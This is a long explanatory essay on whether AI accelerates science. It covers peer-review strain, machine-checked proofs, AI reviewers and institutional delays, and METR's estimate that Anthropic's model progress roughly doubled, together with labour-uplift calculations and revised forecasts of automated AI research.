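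arXiv has tried other measures. Authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a one-year suspension, CERN Courier (2026) reports. For review articles and position papers in computer science, arXiv now relies more on outside peer review, according to The Decoder. That saves its moderators work but gives more to the journals and conferences that do the reviewing.

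Reviewers are mostly authors themselves, so a field that grows by adding people also adds reviewers. AI instead raises the number of papers per person. Huisman and Smits found an average of 2.2 reports per paper. If each report takes six hours in each of two rounds, an accepted paper requires about 26 hours of reviewing. A researcher who leads two papers a year would have to review for about 53 hours to match the time others spend on those papers. With six papers, the total is nearly 160 hours, or four working weeks, not counting reviews of rejected papers.

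Reviewers may also have lost a quick way to judge papers. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of more than two million preprints that linked the use of language models to up to 60% more manuscripts. Complex writing used to be associated with a higher chance of publication, but in papers written with AI it was associated with a lower one. If good prose no longer helps identify good work, editors and reviewers have to read more of each paper before rejecting it.

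### Whether more papers mean more progress

Faster review would not guarantee faster science. In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI could widen an existing gap between the number of papers and the rate of progress. Annual publications grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet scientists surveyed about Nobel-winning discoveries rated those from earlier decades about as highly as more recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that every measure of progress has flaws. For example, one citation-based measure of "disruptive" research does not count AlphaFold as disruptive.

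Narayanan and Kapoor compare using AI to produce papers faster to widening a road that leads to a toll booth. They think overproduction may cause part of the slowdown in scientific progress, because scientists can read only so much. Suppose a field publishes 2,000 papers a year, 20 of them important, and each researcher reads 200 chosen at random. Each important paper then reaches about 10% of the field. If AI doubles the number of both important and unimportant papers, and researchers still read 200, each important paper reaches only about 5%. Researchers cope by concentrating on papers that are already well known, so an unfamiliar idea has less chance of catching on. Universities reward publication counts, which encourages safe projects and still more papers.

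Errors are their other main concern. Mistakes in the use of machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields before generative AI became common. Reviewers seldom look at the code behind a paper, and often can't. Authors had promised to share the data and code for 1,800 biomedical papers, but didn't do so for 93% of them. Other groups can lose months by building on an undetected error.

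The historical evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for its proposed cause. As in drug research, harder problems could slow progress even if the extra papers do no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that new tools and new fields keep supplying easier problems, so harder problems can explain only part of the slowdown. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the slowdown they explain.

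Requarth describes more recent, suggestive evidence from a study of 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics under study shrank by nearly 5%, and researchers engaged with one another's work 22% less. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* presents the career benefits as associations, not proven effects.

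The best reply to the essay came from a reader, who pointed out that it discusses AI much like the language models of mid-2025, while the forecasts it criticises are about far more capable systems. An AI system that can read all 4,000 papers doesn't have to ignore the unfamiliar ones. It could also rerun analyses, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention projects that use AI to find errors in published papers. They also suggest that once papers take almost no effort to write, universities may have to stop counting them. The reply is weaker where people still have to judge the AI's findings, because their attention is limited.

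### Mathematics and machine-checked proofs

Mathematics needs no cells, patients or instruments. If a proof is written in Lean, a small, well-tested program checks that each step follows from the ones before, so nobody has to trust the proof's author, whether a person or an AI system.

Checking proofs by computer removes a long delay. In Huisman and Smits's data, accepted papers in mathematics and computer science spent an average of 22 weeks in review. Suppose a proof takes 40 weeks to find, 22 weeks to check and 10 weeks for other mathematicians to absorb, or 72 weeks in all. If AI finds the proof in a week and people check it in the usual way, the total is 33 weeks, a speedup of 2.2. If a computer checks the proof instead, also in a week, the total falls to 12 weeks, a speedup of 6, and 10 of those weeks are for mathematicians to absorb the proof.

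The clearest recent example is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. It held that the worst-case solving time must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found, together with a Lean proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

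People still had to make sure that the formal statement meant what mathematicians intended, because Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement it is given. If the definition of running time accidentally left out some of the algorithm's steps, Lean could accept a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. But checking a page of definitions takes much less time than checking a long proof. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers also posted simpler proofs within days. It takes longer to go through the many results that had assumed the hypothesis in order to show that other problems are hard, and work out which of them can be supported in other ways.

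Narayanan and Kapoor would regard this human work as the main purpose of mathematics. They quote the mathematician William Thurston, who proved so many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that others left the field. His papers were hard to follow, and others could no longer get credit for the most prominent results. Thurston thought neighbouring areas would have advanced much faster if people had stayed. AI could drive researchers away from many fields at once. In the first days after the refutation, researchers instead rushed to simplify the result, but it was exceptionally famous, and if an AI system proves 1,000 obscure theorems, most of them may go unread.

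### AI as a reviewer

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean, so an AI reviewer has to judge methods and evidence much as a person would. The biomedical paper cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models caught several mathematical and conceptual errors but missed others, and in which editors found AI reviews accurate enough to be helpful. Today's models are far more capable, so those results probably understate what AI can now do.

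Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 300 of them with a serious error. An AI reviewer catches 80% of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. If the editor rejects all 310 flagged papers, including 70 sound ones, human reviewers receive the other 690, and the share with a serious error falls from 30% to about 9%. But if AI also doubles submissions, human reviewers receive 1,380 papers, more than the original 1,000.

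AI could add checks that people almost never do, such as running the code behind every paper. This would improve quality without saving reviewers time. It would depend on authors sharing their code and data, which a journal can require without AI.

Even if every paper were checked perfectly, someone would still have to decide which sound papers deserve attention. McGargill and colleagues had reviewers score quality (rigour) separately from impact (how far a finding advances understanding). Reviewers of the same manuscript disagreed more about impact than about quality. In this small sample of 18 manuscripts, differences in quality accounted for about half of the variation in impact scores between manuscripts, so an AI system that measured rigour perfectly would still leave much of the ranking undecided. Most of the reviewers (89%) agreed that a study's true impact often becomes clear only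 with time.

AI reviewers will therefore probably ease the bottleneck in finding errors before the one in judging importance. Developers could train a model to predict citations, but it might favour topics that are already popular. Training it to predict lasting value would require papers whose value is already clear, and most of those are years old.

### Approvals, contracts and hiring

Many delays come before there is a result to review. Blekhman lists ethics and animal-care approvals, biosafety clearance, contracts for sharing data or biological materials between universities, and permission to use protected genomic data, all of which can take many months. Blekhman adds that hiring is slow, visas can add months or years, and training a scientist to work independently takes years, but gives no sources for these durations. The biomedical paper cites a study of how 66 European ethics boards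 handled the same protocol, which found average approval times of 50 to 138 days. Because the protocol was the same, the variation came from the boards and the rules they work under.

Projects with many partners are especially slow to start because they cannot begin until every partner has signed. If each of ten universities has an 80% chance of signing an agreement within three months, the chance that all ten sign in that time is 11%. AI can draft the agreement in minutes, but each university's lawyers still have to accept it. Raising each university's chance to 95%, perhaps with a standard contract, would raise the overall chance to 60%.

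Institutions can also keep approvals from delaying experiments by arranging them in advance. Blekhman describes Capable, a startup that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. The company built its own animal facility, had its protocols approved beforehand and kept veterinarians on standby. A university could similarly pre-approve routine types of experiment, although unusual ones would still need individual review.

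American scientists also spend about 45% of their time on administration, according to an estimate by a former official of the US National Institutes of Health that Requarth cites. If AI halved that, they would have 1.4 times as much time for everything else. This gain could disappear if researchers also used AI to write more grant applications. About 19% of applications to Britain's main public research funder succeed, according to Requarth. If everyone submitted twice as many and the budget stayed the same, the success rate would fall to about 9.5% and reviewers would have twice as much to read. Funders could prevent this by limiting the number of applications per person, as arXiv has done with papers.

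## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

AI companies avoid many of these delays. Their researchers can test an idea on the company's own chips and use it in the next model without waiting for a journal, an ethics board or a university's lawyers. The companies also run similar tests on every model, which gives them a record of how fast capabilities advance. Outsiders can use that record to estimate the speedup in progress directly instead of inferring it from time saved on single tasks.

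### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

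METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth.

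| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Results from other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 may be too low.

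Readers can't check much of the rest, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a test of Amdahl's argument needs most. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't verify this finding. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

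METR has some reason to be lenient with companies, because its work depends on their cooperation. It acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The difference between "nearly two" and "two" matters at Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR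 calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The interval on the main estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to show whether the speedup has reached two.

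### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its reasons for the 80% figure are redacted.

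The strongest public case for another cause is a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, since the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. That doubling could be the result of the same improvement in training, a year later. Epoch AI found that reasoning models as a group improved two to three times as fast as other models, so a change in training method can produce an effect of this size.

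A large new model could also explain part of the rise. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and shows that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic built its Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. On that reading, AI contributed less than the main estimate suggests, but some acceleration remains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the jump could explain the whole rise if only the public models are considered, though the unreleased models are harder to explain that way.

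If coding agents are the main cause, other companies that use them heavily should be speeding up too. Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to extra compute and investment. But in late November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building newer models a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the gains came very recently or Kavukcuoglu was using a looser standard.

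More data on Anthropic's models would also help. After a one-time improvement in training, the index should rise along a steeper but straight line, whereas if AI is speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper. One year of scores from a few models isn't enough to distinguish the two.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If METR is right about both the speedup and its cause, AI must be helping individual researchers far more than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

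Cotra's calculation starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers that researchers have found. Suppose training compute used to triple every year and better methods tripled effective compute again, so that it grew ninefold a year. Doubling that pace would fit two years of growth into one, which means 81-fold growth. If training compute still only triples, better methods have to contribute the remaining factor of 27 in one year, which used to take three years.

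The answer depends on how much of the earlier progress came from better methods. In the example, better methods contributed half of the growth rate. If they had contributed two-thirds, researchers would have to find multipliers 2.5 times as fast instead of three times. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain.

Finding these multipliers takes experiment compute as well as labour. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas production function with equal weights, so if compute is fixed, output grows with the square root of labour. Finding multipliers twice as fast then takes four times the labour, and finding them three times as fast takes nine times the labour.

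Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and growth in staff and compute was just enough to sustain the company's old pace of one doubling a year. The company now makes two a year. After a year it is one doubling ahead of where it would have been, so research is 1.5 times harder. To keep up the new pace, it needs 2 × 1.5 = 3 times the research output it would otherwise have had, which raises the required labour uplift from 4 to 9. If the company instead made three doublings a year, the same reasoning would raise the requirement from 9 to about 46.

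Cotra's own figure for today is about 10, with substantially more or less also plausible.

| Step | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | METR's central estimate is right, and AI caused the speedup | 2 times |
| Finding compute multipliers | Training compute grows at its old rate, and better methods supplied half or more of earlier progress | 2 to 3 times |
| Labour uplift at the start | Labour and experiment compute carry equal weight and can partly replace each other | 4 to 9 times |
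| Labour uplift now | Each improvement is harder to find than the last, and progress has been fast for several months | About 10 times |

The estimate further assumes that experiment compute also grew no faster than before. If Anthropic had twice as much as the old trend would have given, the starting requirement would fall from 4–9 to 2–4.5. METR is confident about training compute, but experiment compute could still have grown faster, because a company can move chips between training and experiments.

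Cotra points out that an uplift of 10 is worth much more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people do less than ten times the work of one.

Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the calculated figure could easily be off by a factor of two or more, and METR's 2025 trial showed how unreliable self-reported speedups can be.

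### What staff reports and code counts had suggested

Staff estimates have risen quickly. In an earlier Anthropic document, the company's heaviest AI users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. Several participants in a forum thread started by wunan doubted these figures, partly because of METR's trial. The fourfold gain Anthropic reported with Mythos Preview was the median estimate from 130 research employees in March 2026, for projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

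Outsiders gave much lower estimates. Redwood Research guessed that the labour uplift was 1.55. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speedup of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence of low risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

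Nobody has since established which estimate for the spring was right. One version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which is meant to match METR's findings, assumes that AI was making overall progress 1.2 times as fast in May. Under Cotra's assumptions, with half of earlier progress coming from better methods, that corresponds to a labour uplift of about 2, which is slightly above Redwood Research's guess and half of what staff reported.

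Code counts are an even worse measure of progress. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic says its eightfold increase in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI also wrote most of Google DeepMind's code, without a measurable change in the company's rate of progress, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes.

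A commenter on Kwa's analysis of the eightfold figure described a limit on how much extra code a researcher can use. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each unit of research needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could do only twice as much of the other work and so use only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that the extra code replaces some other work, or that most of the extra code adds little. Another commenter favoured the second explanation for product development, where a team can test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

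Anthropic's engineers use AI for some work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But if nobody would have spent that time on it, the fixes did not make the next model arrive four years sooner.

### A twofold gain from a twelvefold uplift

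Both sceptics and believers in rapid acceleration can cite these figures. The table converts labour uplift into overall progress with Cotra's equal weights, again assuming that half of earlier progress came from better methods. It does not account for easy ideas running out. The last column replaces Cobb-Douglas with the much stronger bottleneck of θ = −1.

| Labour uplift | Overall progress, θ = 0 | Overall progress, θ = −1 |
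|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research's guess, spring 2026) | 1.12 times | 1.11 times |
| 4 (Anthropic staff, March 2026) | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 (Anthropic staff, autumn 2026) | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 1.5 times |

Even on the more generous assumption, a twelvefold uplift produces only 2.2 times the progress, a shortfall that Amdahl's argument predicts. Someone at Anthropic could feel that everything had changed while the company's models improved only about twice as fast as before.

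The other side can reply that hardly anyone expected a twofold gain this soon. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who had defended the logic of AI 2027 against Newman, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The two columns differ much only at the labour uplifts that staff report now. When uplift was small, they were almost the same, so a modest speedup was not evidence of a strong bottleneck.

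Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour has already roughly doubled progress without a matching acceleration in compute, and that this rules out the strong bottlenecks some economists have proposed. The table mostly supports this. With θ = −1, no amount of labour could have raised overall progress above 1.5 times, and METR's main estimate is 1.9, or 1.7 if only AI's share counts. But METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is below that ceiling, and so is the main estimate if compute has a weight of one third instead of one half, which raises the ceiling to 2. The evidence therefore weighs against a severe bottleneck but doesn't rule one out.

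The same observation is consistent with very different futures. Under Amdahl's formula, a twelvefold uplift produces a 2.2-fold gain if about 60% of the work goes faster. Raising the uplift to 100 would then increase the gain to only 2.5, while Cobb-Douglas with Cotra's weights would increase it to 5.5. Davidson thinks compute may well become a tighter constraint later, and that some methods may be discoverable only in ever larger training runs. He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

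### Forecasts after the assessment

The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, changed its forecasts within a week. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had shortened its timelines only slightly. Daniel Kokotajlo expected faster progress than the project's other members, but even the version of the model based on his assumptions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now estimates that AI has reached that speedup, which puts reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

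Their main forecast is for when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which they define as roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo previously gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

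| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears because they all rely heavily on recent data from one company. The earliest date is the least trustworthy because the present situation was very unlikely under the model that produced it, so the forecast now comes from a small group of unusual runs. Requiring the speedup to have been only 1.2 in May makes the forecast later. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

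Their forecast would be too early if the acceleration came mainly from a change in training methods, as nostalgebraist suggests, or if the remaining human work is harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

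Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published a contrary view, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), on the same day as the November update. They accept that AI is transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this would end in superintelligence, and they expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects the world. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

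METR's result is compatible with that view, because it concerns only well-specified tasks. The two groups disagree most about whether AI's ability on those tasks will extend to the rest of research. If AI companies soon need people only for a few open-ended decisions, those decisions could slow progress, which would fit the chasm Kapoor and colleagues describe. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over those decisions too.

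Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments from real research sessions in which an employee had gone in an unhelpful direction, and had various models suggest what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated the AI's suggestion better than the employee's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. This is evidence that the models' judgement is improving, but a fair comparison with employees would also include moments when the employee was right.

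### What the index leaves out

Benchmarks need questions that someone can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks in METR's tests as self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that software can check. Anthropic's index is separate from those tests but has the same general limitation. When people decide which research programme to fund, or whether to believe a strange result, there is no known correct answer yet to score their decision against.

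Test scores also become less informative as models approach the maximum. Bot Mutiny reports that the benchmarks behind Anthropic's index are increasingly saturated, meaning models answer nearly every question correctly. METR warns that its estimates of how long a task AI can complete are unreliable above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

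"Twice as fast" also assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If a point near the top represented only three-quarters as much progress as one lower down, a 1.9-fold increase in points per year would be a 1.4-fold increase in progress.

Research can also score very well on a fixed test without being useful elsewhere. Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method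 did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic releases.
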